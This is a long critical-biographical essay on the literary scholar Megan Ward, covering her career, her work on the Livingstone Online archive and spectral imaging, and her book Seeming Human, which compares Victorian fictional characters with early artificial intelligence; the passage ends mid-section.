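# Megan Ward: scholar of Victorian fiction and artificial intelligence

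## Education, university posts and field of study

Megan Ward is a literary scholar at Oregon State University who works on Victorian fiction and its connections with artificial intelligence. She mainly studies how novelists make characters seem real, and what their methods share with those engineers use to make machines seem human. Her book *Seeming Human* (2018) is about Victorian characters and early AI. She has also served as associate director of Livingstone Online, a digital archive of the explorer David Livingstone.

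### Degrees and posts

Ward holds a B.A. from Lawrence University, an M.Phil. from Oxford, and an M.A. and Ph.D. from Rutgers University, according to *The Romance of Technology*, Iowa State University's notice for her lecture on October 15, 2026. She received the doctorate in May 2008 with a dissertation on the senses in Victorian writing, *Feeling middle class*. Kate Flint, a scholar of Victorian literature and visual culture, chaired the committee. The same Megan Ward wrote the later book on AI. Although the name is not rare and the dissertation's subject is some distance from computers, *Seeming Human*, an entry among the Rutgers English department's alumni books, lists the AI book with the year 2008.

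After Rutgers, Ward taught as an assistant professor at Point Park University in Pittsburgh. The years are uncertain, but they must fall between her 2008 doctorate and the end of 2014. She helped start an annual undergraduate humanities symposium there and was still at the university three years later. In an undated profile, the university lists her courses as Victorian poetry and prose, Romanticism, literary criticism, world literature and English composition. A new course was due that fall on digital humanities, the use of computing to study, edit or publish humanities materials. When the profile was written, she had just given the university's Leonard Finkelhor Lecture, on Victorian novels and cybernetics, a subject she later took up in her book.

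For one assignment from those years, students in the Victorian course picked an object from a literary text, researched it, and worked out how knowing more about it changes the reading of the text. Scholars call this the study of material culture, and the same interest turns up in almost everything Ward did later.

By December 2014 Ward had moved to Oregon State. p19's *Megan Ward on The Material History of a Digital Archive*, the notice for a talk that month, describes her as an assistant professor of English and associate director of Livingstone Online who was working on the book that became *Seeming Human*. She had become an associate professor by January 2026. Visible Magazine's *Megan Ward*, an undated author's note, also gives this rank and lists a fellowship from The OpEd Project, which coaches scholars and other experts to write opinion pieces.

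Her current title is not entirely clear. In April 2026 Oregon State University listed her as "Director of Humanities Initiatives and Associate Professor of English". Six months later Iowa State University introduced her as a professor in Oregon State's School of Writing, Literature, and Film and as director of two research centers. The word "professor" is weak evidence of a promotion, because Americans often use it for assistant, associate and full professors alike, and Oregon State's list, which separates full professors from associate professors, had Ward among the associates in the spring. The directorships fit the April title more easily, since "Humanities Initiatives" may cover both centers.

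The older of the two is the Center for the Humanities. David Robinson, a scholar of Emerson and Thoreau, ran it from 2001 to 2017, according to Oregon State University's *Who we are*. The center supports research and creative work by faculty and students in the humanities, the arts and the interpretive social sciences, and holds public events. The 2025 events listed in Oregon State University's *Center for the Humanities* include a talk by the Holocaust survivor Irene Butter and a session for teachers called "Beyond the Essay".

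The other, the Center for Material Cultures Research in Archaeology, Art, and Indigenous Studies, is new and is more a physical place than a program. *New research center to unearth objects’ stories through 3D scanning*, a report by Samson Naleway in the student newspaper, The Daily Barometer (January 12, 2026), describes 6,400 square feet of classrooms and offices on the fourth floor of Fairbanks Hall. That floor had been closed to the public since the 1960s, and a new elevator made it usable again. The project's budget was $4.3 million, part of it from a National Endowment for the Humanities grant. Ward told the newspaper that anyone whose work involves objects can use the center, for example to scan ancient stone tools, bead regalia for powwows or make books.

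Much of the center's early use looks likely to be archaeological. Loren Davis, an anthropologist at Oregon State, planned a course in which undergraduates scan objects, build digital collections from the scans and tell the objects' stories. The longer-term aim was to put the university's artifacts online for the public to see. Davis also works with the Nez Perce tribe on finds from the Cooper's Ferry site in Idaho. The center also provides a classroom for the Indigenous studies minor, which had grown to more than 70 students in three years. Ward's other center, the Center for the Humanities, hosted the new center's first event. According to Oregon State University's *Digging Music*, the event was about Maxville, a 1920s company logging town where many African American families lived, and where excavators had recently found the site of one family's home and pieces of vinyl records.

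### The field and its terms

Ward studies Victorian realism, the style of nineteenth-century British fiction that presents ordinary life and people as if they were real. Its usual subjects are marriage, money, work and gossip. Realism also takes other forms. Goodlad (2016), surveying scholarship on everything from late Victorian theater to postcolonial African fiction, stresses how flexible realism is and how much it has varied over time, and declines to tie it to any single genre, period or technique. Critics still argue about what unites Victorian realism.

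Ward has taught George Eliot's *Middlemarch* (1871–72). UC Santa Cruz's *Megan Ward* accompanies her short recorded talk on political reform in the novel. Judging by the students' comments, Ward connected the Reform Bill, which changed who had representation in Parliament, with the way Eliot represents people in the novel.

Dorothea is an idealistic young woman who marries an elderly scholar because she thinks he has a great mind, and discovers on their honeymoon that he does not. She is a realist character, meaning an invented person in a realist novel whom readers take as lifelike. They pity her, argue over whether she should have known better, and wonder what she might have done with a university education, though they know she never existed.

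That lifelike quality is called verisimilitude. The term describes how real something seems to an observer, and leaves open what, if anything, lies behind the appearance. Both a waxwork and a forged letter can have it.

Interiority is a character's inner life of thought and feeling, as a novel presents it. In Middlemarch, when Dorothea sits crying in Rome a few weeks after her wedding, Eliot gives several pages to a disappointment that Dorothea could not have put into words herself. No one in life has that kind of access to another person. Much criticism has more or less assumed that interiority is what makes Dorothea seem real.

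The last pair of terms comes from the novelist E. M. Forster, who in *Aspects of the Novel* (1927) divided characters into flat and round. A flat character is built on a single trait and can be summed up in a sentence. A round character is complex and can surprise the reader, which Forster thought must be done convincingly. Dorothea is round. Late in the book, she comes to believe that the man she loves is involved with another man's wife. She spends a night in misery, then goes in the morning to offer the woman her help. Few readers expect this, but most find it believable. Her uncle, Mr. Brooke, is flat. Whatever the topic, he says he once went into it himself and found that it would not do to go too far.

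Mr. Brooke also seems real, and most people have met someone like him. Yet Eliot shows little of his inner life, he hardly changes, and after two chapters a reader could predict what he will say, so something other than interiority or roundness must make him seem real. Forster noticed the same difficulty in Dickens, whose characters he thought nearly all flat but who still conveys a strong sense of human depth. The traditional history of the novel, as Rutgers University summarizes it in describing *Seeming Human*, concentrates on the development of interiority and on a shift from flat to round characters in the Victorian period. That history does not easily explain characters like Mr. Brooke, and Ward's book is in large part an attempt to account for what it leaves out.

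### Early articles

Ward's first articles came before any of the work on machines. p19 lists three journals that had published Ward by 2014, including *Victorian Periodicals Review* and *SEL Studies in English Literature 1500–1900*. The articles in these two journals each have a counterpart in Ward's dissertation.

Ward claims there that the Victorian middle class used the senses to train the self as well as to gather information. In this process, which she calls "guided sensing," people learned to have particular sensations and to recognize them as what it feels like to be middle class. The four chapters cover taste, professionalism, fidelity and cultivation. Men and women were trained differently. In Dickens's *Bleak House* and Wilkie Collins's *The Moonstone*, both of which feature a detective, men display their sharp senses to gain professional standing. Women learned something closer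 to the opposite. In the later novels, Trollope's *The Eustace Diamonds* and Hardy's *The Woodlanders*, Ward finds that confidence in the practice declines as the story of the individual who rises in the world loses its appeal. She ends by suggesting that this middle-class way of perceiving was a social experience that felt singular, because people had learned from others the responses they considered most private.

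The women's half of the argument is based on a magazine that Ward wrote about in "'A Charm in those Fingers': Patterns, Taste, and the *Englishwoman's Domestic Magazine*," published in *Victorian Periodicals Review* in the fall of 2008, a few months after her degree. According to the magazine's entry in the Waterloo Directory, a reference work on Victorian periodicals, Samuel Beeton started the monthly in 1852 at twopence, and it was the first cheap magazine in Britain specifically for middle-class women. It carried fiction, recipes, household advice, and dress and needlework patterns. Circulation grew from 5,000 in the first year to about 50,000 by 1857, and in 1860 Beeton relaunched it at sixpence with colored fashion plates from Paris.

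Ward's article covers the eight years before the relaunch, when in her account the magazine linked its readers' class ambitions to "the related virtues of domesticity and routine". Her dissertation chapter on the same magazine makes the sharper claim that its talk of taste encouraged women to disregard their senses in order to appear tasteful. The patterns in the article's title fit this argument well, since women who follow the same printed diagram will make the same collar without needing to trust their own eyes.

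A magazine is much better evidence of what its editors wanted readers to feel than of what readers felt, and some of those 50,000 women presumably bought it for the serials. Ward frames the claim as one about representations of the senses, which partly protects it from this objection. But "guided sensing" is also supposed to have instilled sensations in actual bodies, and a historian would want letters and diaries as well to show that.

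The *SEL* article, *The Woodlanders and the Cultivation of Realism* (2011), is the more ambitious of the two and is where Ward first addresses realism directly. In Hardy's 1887 novel, a timber merchant in a woodland village sends his daughter, Grace Melbury, to an expensive school, then finds her too refined for Giles Winterborne, the local man who had expected to marry her. She marries a doctor, who is unfaithful. "Cultivation" in the book therefore means both growing trees and refining people. In the familiar view, Hardy mourns an older rural life and resents the modern cultivation that disrupts it.

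Ward accepts that Hardy is suspicious of cultivation but rejects the nostalgia. On her reading, his suspicion comes from doubts about nature rather than culture. For Hardy, nature is no more real than cultivation and probably never has been, so there is no genuine rural self beneath the schooling to return to. Mid-century realism depended on a story of individual development, in which a young person learns, rises or falls, and ends up somewhere new. Cultivation in *The Woodlanders* is circular, which undoes that progression. Ward thinks Hardy was giving realism a new direction, though critics have often taken features like this as a sign that he was leaving it behind. If the self is cultivated, a realist at the end of the century has to depict that cultivation, including its surfaces.

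Hardy's text gives her a fair amount of support. The plot is circular, since Grace leaves her husband and goes back to him after Giles dies. The woods are not idyllic either. In one well-known passage, Hardy compares them to a city slum, with deformed leaves and ivy slowly strangling the saplings. Giles is harder to reconcile with her reading. He has an almost magical gift for making trees grow and a sympathy with them that Hardy seems to admire without irony, which supports a nostalgic reading. This does not settle the matter, though, because Giles is planting firs for a timber merchant in the scene that shows his gift.

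## Livingstone Online and the study of digital archives

Livingstone Online is a free digital archive of the papers of David Livingstone (1813–73), the Scottish missionary, physician and abolitionist who explored Africa. It resembles an online scholarly edition, with photographs of manuscripts, transcriptions and notes. This places it on the more traditional side of the digital humanities, a field in which some scholars use computers to find patterns across thousands of novels.

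Ward says that her interest in Victorian machines led her to Livingstone Online, according to Michelle Klampe's profile of her in *Guiding Communities* (2015), from Oregon State University's College of Liberal Arts. She was interested in the phonograph and the difference engine, an automated mechanical calculator, and it struck her that current technology might also be a way to think about the past. She began looking into digital projects on the Victorian period and contacted Adrian Wisnicki, the literary scholar who led the Livingstone work.

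*A Brief History of Livingstone Online (2004-2013)* (Kumari and Wisnicki, 2015) traces the archive to Chris Lawrence, a professor at University College London, who had noticed that nineteenth-century surgeons, much like explorers, presented themselves as heroic men entering unknown territory. Livingstone made a good test case because he left more than 2,000 letters and no definitive edition of them existed. The pilot started in August 2005, and the site opened in May 2006 with about 70 letters. The team later found almost 30 uncatalogued manuscripts, some by searching the telephone directory for descendants of people Livingstone had written to. Wisnicki joined in 2009 and became co-director in 2010, just as the London research center behind the project began to close. The public site then did not change until 2015.

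### How spectral imaging works

Wisnicki was looking for Livingstone's last field diaries, and one of them was nearly unreadable. In 1871 Livingstone was stranded for five months in Nyangwe, a village in the Congo, with no writing paper and almost no ink. He made ink from the seeds of a local berry and wrote over an old copy of *The Standard*, a London newspaper, at right angles to the print. Unlike the newsprint, his ink faded. In *The Nyangwe Diary of David Livingstone*, Wisnicki (2012) told the funders that he could see only about 15% of the text when he found the pages in 2009.

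Until then, readers had known these months, when slave traders massacred 400 people at Nyangwe, mostly through the *Last Journals* of 1874. Horace Waller edited that book after Livingstone's death from journals that Livingstone had already revised and redacted, according to EDSITEment's *Dr. Livingstone, Illuminated*. The diary contains what Livingstone wrote before those revisions.

The team used spectral imaging, which *An Introduction to Spectral Imaging* (Wisnicki and Ball, 2017) traces to NASA's studies of the solar system. Several members had already used it on the Archimedes Palimpsest, a medieval prayer book written over scraped-off treatises by Archimedes. In June 2010 they took their equipment to the National Library of Scotland and made a darkroom by hanging blackout curtain lining across half a studio. They photographed each page with a 39-megapixel black-and-white camera under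 one narrow band of light at a time, from ultraviolet through the visible colors to infrared. The photographs of a page line up exactly, so a given pixel shows the same spot in all of them. The diary and some related papers produced 3,032 raw files.

The photographs need further processing before the diary is readable, and this processing relies on different inks responding differently to the same light. In December 2010 Keith Knox, one of the imaging scientists, found that Livingstone's handwriting grew fainter as the wavelength increased and vanished at 940 nanometers, in the infrared, while the newsprint stayed about equally dark throughout. Knox therefore divided the images taken at three shorter wavelengths by the 940-nanometer image, pixel by pixel, as Wisnicki (2017) explains in *Project History (2)*.

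To see why this works, suppose, with made-up numbers, that bare paper has a brightness of 0.8 in both blue light and infrared, and a printed letter has a brightness of 0.2 in both. Dividing the blue image by the infrared one gives 1 for both paper and print, so the print disappears into the page. Livingstone's ink might measure 0.4 in blue light and 0.8 in infrared, the same as the paper. Dividing those gives 0.5, so the handwriting stays dark. Knox put the three resulting images into the red, green and blue channels of a single false-color picture.

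This method could run automatically on every page. For the worst passages, the scientists also used principal component analysis, a statistical technique that recombines all the photographs of a page into a new set, ordered by how much each one varies. With luck, one ink comes out light in one of these images and dark in another. The technique is slow because someone has to look through the results and choose. Together, the techniques recovered nearly the whole diary. Waller's team had transcribed about a third of it, according to Africa at LSE's *Deciphering Livingstone's 1871 Field Diary* (2011).

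### Ward's part in the project

All of that happened before Ward arrived, though the title of the Oregon State profile, "A Lost Diary, Revealed", could suggest otherwise. She was still at Point Park when she met Wisnicki, who was then teaching at Indiana University of Pennsylvania. In early summer 2012, they and their colleagues wrote a grant application to the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, to rebuild and expand the whole archive. Oregon State gives the award as $265,000, while Wisnicki (2016), in *LEAP (2013-2017)*, gives it as $275,000, cut from a request for $350,000.

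A second grant, of $168,000, paid for work on the 1870 field diary, and Ward had more influence on the ideas behind this work. The diary was fairly legible in ordinary light, so there was much less lost text to recover. Wisnicki wanted to test whether imaging could show the history of the pages, including the order in which Livingstone wrote them, who had handled them and where they had been. The Wellcome Trust, the Mellon Foundation and Google had all turned the idea down. According to *Project History* (Wisnicki and Ward, 2017), the project's prospects improved when Ward joined and brought "a much-needed theoretical frame". Ward co-wrote that history, but the dates are consistent with its account. The team applied again in December 2012 and won the grant the following July.

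Ward and Wisnicki went through the existing images page by page, marked stains and other regions of interest, and sent the scientists a prioritized list. Knox and Roger Easton, an imaging scientist at the Rochester Institute of Technology, tried different algorithms and sent back the results for comment. The four published their first findings in *Spectrally Illuminating the Hidden Material History of David Livingstone's 1870 Field Diary* (Wisnicki, Ward and colleagues, 2016). The paper reports that the method can help show how Livingstone composed the diary and bring out physical features that the naked eye misses.

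Much of Ward's other work was editing. She and Heather Ball, a librarian, led the transcription of 12 of Livingstone's 17 surviving late field diaries, a 700-page journal and a large group of letters. Each transcription went through seven stages of production and checking. Ward and Kate Simpson, the project's outreach coordinator in Britain, also wrote worksheets on slavery, global citizenship and African culture, which the team tested with school groups at the museum in Livingstone's childhood home.

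The rebuilt site opened in beta in June 2015 with more than 7,500 images, according to the university announcement reproduced in Price's *Scottish Explorer David Livingstone's Writings, Drawings Now Available Through Online Archive* (2015). By 2018 Ward had moved up from associate director to co-director, her title in Livingstone Online's *Project Teams* (2018). The edition of the 1870 diary was published in full in April 2017 and two years later earned the Modern Language Association's seal for scholarly editions, on the recommendation of a reviewer who called it "a masterwork of scholarly editing".

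### "More material than the materials"

In "The Material History of a Digital Archive", a December 2014 talk to p19, a Philadelphia group for nineteenth-century studies, Ward argued against the common view that a digital copy is an inferior stand-in for the original. Spectral images of Livingstone's faded, crumbling diaries are more legible than the diaries themselves, and she concluded that the images are "in some ways, more material than the materials".

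The claim about legibility is plainly true of the 1871 diary, which hardly anyone could read before. The step from legible to material is harder to accept. Knox's images are legible because they remove the newspaper, which is a large part of the physical diary and the best evidence of how desperate Livingstone was for paper.

The work on the 1870 diary suits Ward's argument better, because the processing brings out the page as well as the words. In a 2017 conference paper in *Livingstone Online*, Ward and Wisnicki describe images that separate Livingstone's first draft from his later additions and from additions in other hands. Other images show unsuspected stains. These are physical facts about the paper that a reader holding it would miss. Even so, one could say that the image is a very good instrument for studying the page, as an X-ray is for studying a body, and an X-ray is not more bodily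 than the patient. Ward's phrase "in some ways" allows this reading.

Six months after the talk, Ward went to Britain for the relaunch and handled some of the diaries, having worked only from images for two years. She told Klampe that holding the originals made her realize "how powerful these idiosyncratic objects from the past become". Her reaction is consistent with the talk, since an image can be more legible than a diary without affecting the viewer in the same way. But it suggests that the images had left something out, even for someone who had studied them closely enough to notice squashed flies and drops of blood.

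Ward was most struck that the diaries exist at all. Livingstone meant them as raw notes for books and scientific papers. They survive because he died before he could publish that work, and because he was a Victorian hero whose scraps people kept. (He died in 1873, not 1871 as stated in the profile.) Historians now treat the diaries as authoritative accounts of exploration and the slave trade, and Ward argues that this authority depends on their accidental survival.

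### Archives and empire

Livingstone is an awkward person to build an archive around. He campaigned against the slave trade, but his journeys also helped open Africa to European rule. His notes are sometimes the only written source for a place or a people, so historians of Africa depend on a British visitor's account.

In their 2017 paper, Ward and Wisnicki responded to scholars such as Kimberly Christen, who had criticized the assumption that it is always good to put everything online for everyone, because free access can extend the old imperial habit of collecting other people's knowledge. They propose what they call "access beyond openness". Their edition has a glossary of some 500 people, groups, places and geographical features, including villages and African and Arab individuals who appear in few or no other records. Their essays trace informants whom Livingstone did not credit. The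 site works on mobile phones, which many people in Africa mainly use to reach the internet, and just under a quarter of the partner archives are African.

These are improvements, though most of them amount to more openness, handled with more care. Christen argued, in part, that some communities have good reasons to keep knowledge restricted, and none of the paper's measures restricts anything. The glossary can give the name of a man Livingstone met, but only as Livingstone heard it and chose to write it down, a limit that editing cannot remove.

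Ward and Wisnicki made a more theoretical version of the argument in *The Archive after Theory* (2019), a chapter about postcolonial digital archives in general. It starts from the "imperial archive", the fantasy of gathering all knowledge in the service of the state. They say most postcolonial projects try to repair the past by recovering colonized voices or putting colonial documents in a new context. More recent critics want archives to focus on the future. Bethany Nowviskie proposes "speculative collections" that would help communities imagine different futures. Jarrett Drake goes much further and argues that reforming an oppressive institution only produces a more mature form of oppression, so archivists should start again with new forms.

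Ward and Wisnicki take a position between these. They want forward-looking archives, but they think no digital archive will ever be free of its imperial predecessor. In their view, builders do better to acknowledge this in the design than to imagine they can break with the past completely. They also observe, fairly, that Drake is not very clear about what would replace the archive.

Ward and Wisnicki cite a harder objection from Siobhan Senier, who complained in 2014 that the best-funded digital archives tend to favor colonial collections over those that tribal communities have looked after themselves, often for centuries. Livingstone Online, with more than $400,000 from two federal grants, is a fairly good example, but the chapter does not apply the criticism to it. Ward and Wisnicki could answer that the papers exist, that historians will use them anyway, and that a critical edition is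 better than Waller's. That seems to me a sound defense of editing Livingstone, but it doesn't settle who should get the next grant.

### Data as scholarship

Ward's later work in the digital humanities moves from manuscripts to datasets. She and Meredith Martin are the founding editors of the Nineteenth-Century Data Collective, which reviews and publishes literary and cultural data from about 1800 to 1900 on a site run by Princeton University Library. Contributors submit a dataset with an essay of 1,000 to 1,500 words on the choices and labor behind it. If the reviewers accept it, the dataset gets a permanent identifier and counts as a peer-reviewed publication. Because a dataset alone does not usually help anyone get a job in an English department, this recognition matters to graduate students and junior scholars, whom the editors particularly encourage to submit.

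Martin and Ward call data work "interpretive labor", and the datasets in the Nineteenth-Century Data Collective's *Our Data* support this description. One is a bibliography of the poet Algernon Charles Swinburne's library and "presumed reading", so someone had to decide what he had probably read. Another uses 11 million Library of Congress records to examine when New York overtook Boston as the capital of American literature. A third counts daily Twitter references to 115 nineteenth-century American poets, going back to 2006. It relies on text searches, so whoever chose the search terms had to decide what counts as a mention of Walt Whitman rather than someone else named Whitman.

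In January 2025 Ward and Sarah Allison, a scholar of Victorian literature who also works with computational methods, publicized an issue of the journal *Studies in the Novel*. Ward's role in the issue is unclear. She may have guest-edited it with Allison or contributed to it, since both editors and contributors promote special issues.

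## Seeming Human and its theory of character

Ward developed her theory of character while working on Livingstone Online. She presented an early version on April 4, 2012, in her Point Park lecture, "Realism and Robots: The Victorian Novel and Cybernetics". In Point Park University's *Assistant Professor Megan Ward Will Connect Victorian Novels with Artificial Intelligence* (2012), she explained that Victorian novelists developed characters through repetition and that early AI copied humans in a similar way almost a century later. Studying the novels would therefore reveal "the hidden cultural roots of invention".

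An article followed in *Configurations*, a journal of literature, science and technology. IsisCB, an index of writing on the history of science, lists it under 2013 as "Our Posthuman Past: Victorian Realism, Cybernetics, and the Problem of Information". According to P19 (2014), Ward was calling the book "Human Reproductions: Victorian Realist Character and Artificial Intelligence" in December 2014. The book had its final title by May 2018, when she discussed it at Edinburgh Napier University, and Ohio State University Press published it that August.

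In 2012 Ward wanted to use the novels to help explain the machines. That is a historical claim, and it needs evidence that engineers inherited something from novelists. In *Seeming Human* she mostly does the reverse, which only requires the comparison to be illuminating, but she never quite dropped the earlier claim.

### The case against interiority

Since Ian Watt's *The Rise of the Novel* (1957), critics have tended to define realism by its attention to inner life. In her introduction, Ward says this had become a commonplace by 2007, when the critic George Levine repeated it. On this view, novelists got better over time at showing minds. Their best-known technique is free indirect discourse, in which a third-person narrator adopts a character's own thoughts and phrasing without a marker such as "she thought". Critics dismiss characters who lack this kind of depth as stereotypes, or defend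 them by deciding that the novelist was deliberately writing against realism.

Ward finds an inconsistency in how critics defend realism. When opponents call it politically conservative, its defenders usually reply that realist novels openly draw attention to their own artifice. But they seldom extend this argument to the characters, whom they expect to think as people do, even though characters are as artificial as the rest of the book.

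She therefore looks for a theory of character in other things that people built to seem human. Engineers from the 1940s through the 1960s could not make a person, so they had to ask which behaviors, surfaces and connections would give the impression of one. Ward thinks their answers apply to novels too. According to Ohio State University Press's summary, "routinization, predictability, automation, and even flatness" are features of realist characters. On this account, readers have mistaken mechanical behavior for a failure of realism because it is the part of themselves they least want to call human.

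In the introduction, Ward has the fairly modest aims of tempering the dominance of inner life and offering an alternative history of realist character alongside the usual one. The summary's stronger claim, that we "must" turn to machines to understand why these characters seem human, is much harder to defend, since Forster noticed the problem with Dickens in 1927 without using a computer.

### Feedback and domestic realism

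Each of the four chapters pairs one aspect of character with ideas from early AI. The titles of the last two name Trollope, Hardy and Henry James, so the other novelists the publisher lists, Elizabeth Gaskell and Margaret Oliphant, are probably discussed in the first two.

The chapter on development uses cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of how machines and living things regulate themselves through feedback. A feedback loop needs a goal, a way to measure the distance from that goal, and a correction that depends on the measurement. If a heater is set to 20 degrees in a room at 16, and it closes half the remaining gap at each step, the room goes to 18, then 19, then 19.5. The heater repeats the same operation on each new error, without a model of the room or a plan.

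Some early machines looked surprisingly alive on this principle. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small wheeled robots, called tortoises, with a light sensor, a touch sensor and simple circuits. They moved toward dim light, backed away from bright light and worked their way around furniture. Observers often described them as curious or hesitant.

Ward pairs the feedback loop with domestic realism, the fiction of households, courtship and daily routine. Critics usually see development in such novels as linear, with a young person growing up and reaching an end point. A feedback loop suggests circular development, in which the same small adjustment is repeated. Ward had already found a circular pattern, which she called cultivation, in *The Woodlanders*.

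Molly Gibson, the heroine of Gaskell's *Wives and Daughters* (1864–66), is a good test case for the theory in *Seeming Human*. Her father's plan to remarry makes her miserable, and a family friend, Roger Hamley, advises her to think of her father's happiness before her own. She more or less does so for several hundred pages. When her stepmother irritates her, Molly notices her temper rising and corrects it. These repeated corrections are a large part of why she seems entirely real, although no single scene transforms her and a reader looking for a great change of heart might conclude that not much happens to her.

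The comparison is limited because the heater's owner sets its temperature, whereas Molly comes to doubt whether so much self-denial is a good idea. A closer parallel from cybernetics is the homeostat, the psychiatrist Ross Ashby's 1948 machine. It rewired itself at random whenever its readings went out of bounds, until it found a stable arrangement, but it did not assess whether stability was worth having.

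### Information and predictable people

Ward's chapter on predictability uses information theory, which was developed by Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories. In this theory, the harder a message is to predict, the more information it carries. If an event has probability p, learning that it happened gives −log₂ p bits. A fair coin toss gives one bit, and the letter *u* after a *q* in English gives almost none.

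*They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Tireless Bullshitters, and Persuasive Imposters* recounts that Shannon suspected people have much unconscious knowledge of their own language. To measure it, he had someone guess a hidden passage letter by letter, and he supplied the right letter after each mistake. In the example he published in 1951, the guesser got 89 of 129 characters, including spaces, right on the first try. Written English is therefore highly redundant, which helps a reader work out a smudged word from the letters around it.

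Mr. Brooke in *Middlemarch* is redundant in the same way. If a reader is 90% sure that he will back away from what he has just said, hearing him do it gives only about 0.15 bits of information. This predictability counts against him by Forster's standard, but people are also good at predicting their friends and relatives, and would be alarmed if they weren't. A reader who knows Mr. Brooke can also imagine what he would say at a dinner Eliot never describes, which makes him seem to exist between chapters.

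Oliphant gets even more out of repetition in *Miss Marjoribanks* (1866). Lucilla Marjoribanks announces as a girl that her aim in life is to be a comfort to her dear papa, and she keeps saying so while she takes over the social life of a small town. The phrase is a joke by the third or fourth time. Then her father dies and leaves her nearly penniless, and the phrase no longer refers to anyone living. The effect works only because Oliphant has made Lucilla so predictable.

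Predictability can't be enough to make a character lifelike, because bad novels are full of predictable people who seem like cardboard. A theory of verisimilitude ought to explain the difference. Information theory helps a little, since the value of a message depends on which other messages could have been sent instead. Ward's introduction stresses connected surfaces, which suggests that a character's place among the others matters as much as the character's own habits, but this still doesn't explain why Mr. Brooke is funny.

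### Trollope and the Turing test

The Turing test is Ward's clearest example of something seeming human without being human. In his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game, as King's Digital Lab's *Chatbots, communication, and literary scholars* explains. An examiner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and each tries to convince the examiner that it is the human. Turing proposed calling the machine intelligent if the examiner can't tell which is which.

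Turing first described the game with a man and a woman, both hidden from an examiner. The man tries to pass as the woman, and she tries to help the examiner. A machine then takes the man's part. The game was about imitation from the start, and all its players are performing.

The sample answers in the paper are very lifelike but have no depth, and they show what Turing thought a convincing performance would involve. Asked for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the player declines and says it never could write poetry. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, it waits about 30 seconds and gives 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721. Turing later says a machine could make deliberate mistakes of this kind to confuse the examiner.

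Ward pairs Turing with Trollope under the heading of flatness, and her introduction lists "flat fakers" among the kinds of realist character. Trollope's best-known faker is Lizzie Eustace, in *The Eustace Diamonds* (1871–73), a novel Ward had written about in her dissertation. Lizzie is a rich young widow who keeps a £10,000 diamond necklace that her late husband's family claims. When thieves take its empty case from her hotel room, she lets the police believe the diamonds are gone, although they are under her pillow.

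A critic who reads for inner depth will be disappointed by Lizzie, because Trollope offers no truer Lizzie underneath the performance. Even when she sits alone by the sea with a volume of Shelley, she is performing for herself, learning a few lines by heart so that she can quote them later. On the depth model, she is a shallow character despite the length of the book.

Turing's game directs attention to the examiners instead. Lizzie's tears and poetry persuade Lord Fawn, a cautious politician, for long enough that he proposes. Her cousin Frank half knows that she is acting and is moved anyway. The police believe her at first, then ask questions she has not prepared for. Much of the novel consists of these tests, and each shows what a particular person is willing to accept as sincerity. Trollope shows precisely how little Lizzie needs to do and how much her listeners do for her, which reading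 for depth would miss.

The novel goes further than Turing's test in one respect. Turing's examiner does not know whether he is talking to a machine, but Trollope tells his readers almost at once that Lizzie is a liar. She seems real to them even though they know how her deception works, as if the examiner had seen the machine and kept talking to it as a person.

Trollope's honest characters also perform. An essay in The Fortnightly Review argues that he endorses his heroine Lucy as realistic partly because she can perform. She is evidently Lucy Robarts of *Framley Parsonage* (1861), whom Trollope thought one of his most natural girls, and who tells the lord she loves that she does not love him. If so, Trollope does not use performance only to mark frauds.

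### Hardy, James and artificial minds

In the last chapter, Ward discusses two rival ideas of how to build a mind. One is the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958. It takes in many simple signals, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and responds if the total passes a threshold. When it responds wrongly, a rule adjusts the weights. Its knowledge is spread across the connections rather than stored in any single part.

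Allen Newell and Herbert Simon took the other approach. Their Logic Theorist of 1956 stored statements as strings of symbols and applied rules to them to search for a proof. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Newell and Simon later called any such machine a physical symbol system and held that this kind of symbol processing was necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. The theory applies regardless of what the machine is made of or whether it has senses.

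Ward describes the perceptron as a web of embodied sense perceptions and the symbol system as abstracted cognition, so Hardy probably goes with the perceptron and James with the symbol system. Hardy's country people do often think in the way Rosenblatt's perceptron works. In *Far from the Madding Crowd* (1874), Hardy spreads the shepherd Gabriel Oak's thinking across a field and a cottage, as Oak meets a toad crossing the path, then finds a slug on his table and two spiders on the ceiling. If each sign has a weight of 0.4 and the threshold is 1, one or two signs fall short, but all three reach 1.2, so Oak expects rain. He looks to the sheep separately for signs of thunder.

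James is the harder case for Ward, because critics who prize interiority regard him as its master. In the most famous chapter of *The Portrait of a Lady* (1881), Isabel Archer sits by a dying fire for most of a night, hardly moving, and goes over what she knows about her husband. Describing the scene as operations on stored memories captures how methodical she is but leaves out her dread, which is what most readers remember. If a machine model can account for only part of this scene, the scene remains some of the best evidence for the older view of character.

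Ward ends with a short epilogue called "How a Machine Thinks . . .", which returns to "think", a word Turing had tried to set aside.

### Reception

The British Society for Literature and Science (BSLS, 2019) put *Seeming Human* on its five-book shortlist for the best work of 2018, alongside books on modernist physics, the Pre-Raphaelites, autism and Romantic science. The publisher still describes the book as shortlisted, so another title presumably won. Wilson-Bates (2019) reviewed *Seeming Human* for the *Journal of British Studies*, which brought it to historians as well as literary critics.

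The publisher's page carries the usual warm praise. Richard Menke, whose work on Victorian information systems Ward names as one of her inspirations, calls the book "utterly unique". Caroline Levine thinks Ward successfully challenges conventional wisdom about historical method, how realist novels represent consciousness, and the relation between humans and machines.

In *The Male Gaze and Masochism*, an article on Charlotte Brontë, Steenbergh (2024) makes the most pointed criticism, that Ward concentrates on the mind and overlooks sensation and the gendered body. This is a little unfair to the book, since Ward has a chapter on embodied perception and had written a dissertation on the senses. The point about gender is stronger. When Jane Eyre thinks Rochester means to marry someone else and keep her on, she asks him whether he takes her for "an automaton". Steenbergh reads the automaton as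 the unfeeling employee that other people saw in a working woman.

Jane Eyre's outburst to Rochester is awkward for Ward's theory because she claims to be human by denying that she is mechanical, and bases the claim on having as much soul and heart as he does. Social position also affected whom Victorian readers accepted as a person. A gentleman like Mr. Brooke can be as repetitive as he likes and still count as one, while a governess has to argue that she is one.

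### The charge of anachronism

Gaskell died in 1865, more than 80 years before the word "cybernetics" took on its modern sense. A critic who looks for feedback loops in her novels will probably find them, because almost anyone who learns from a mistake can be described in those terms.

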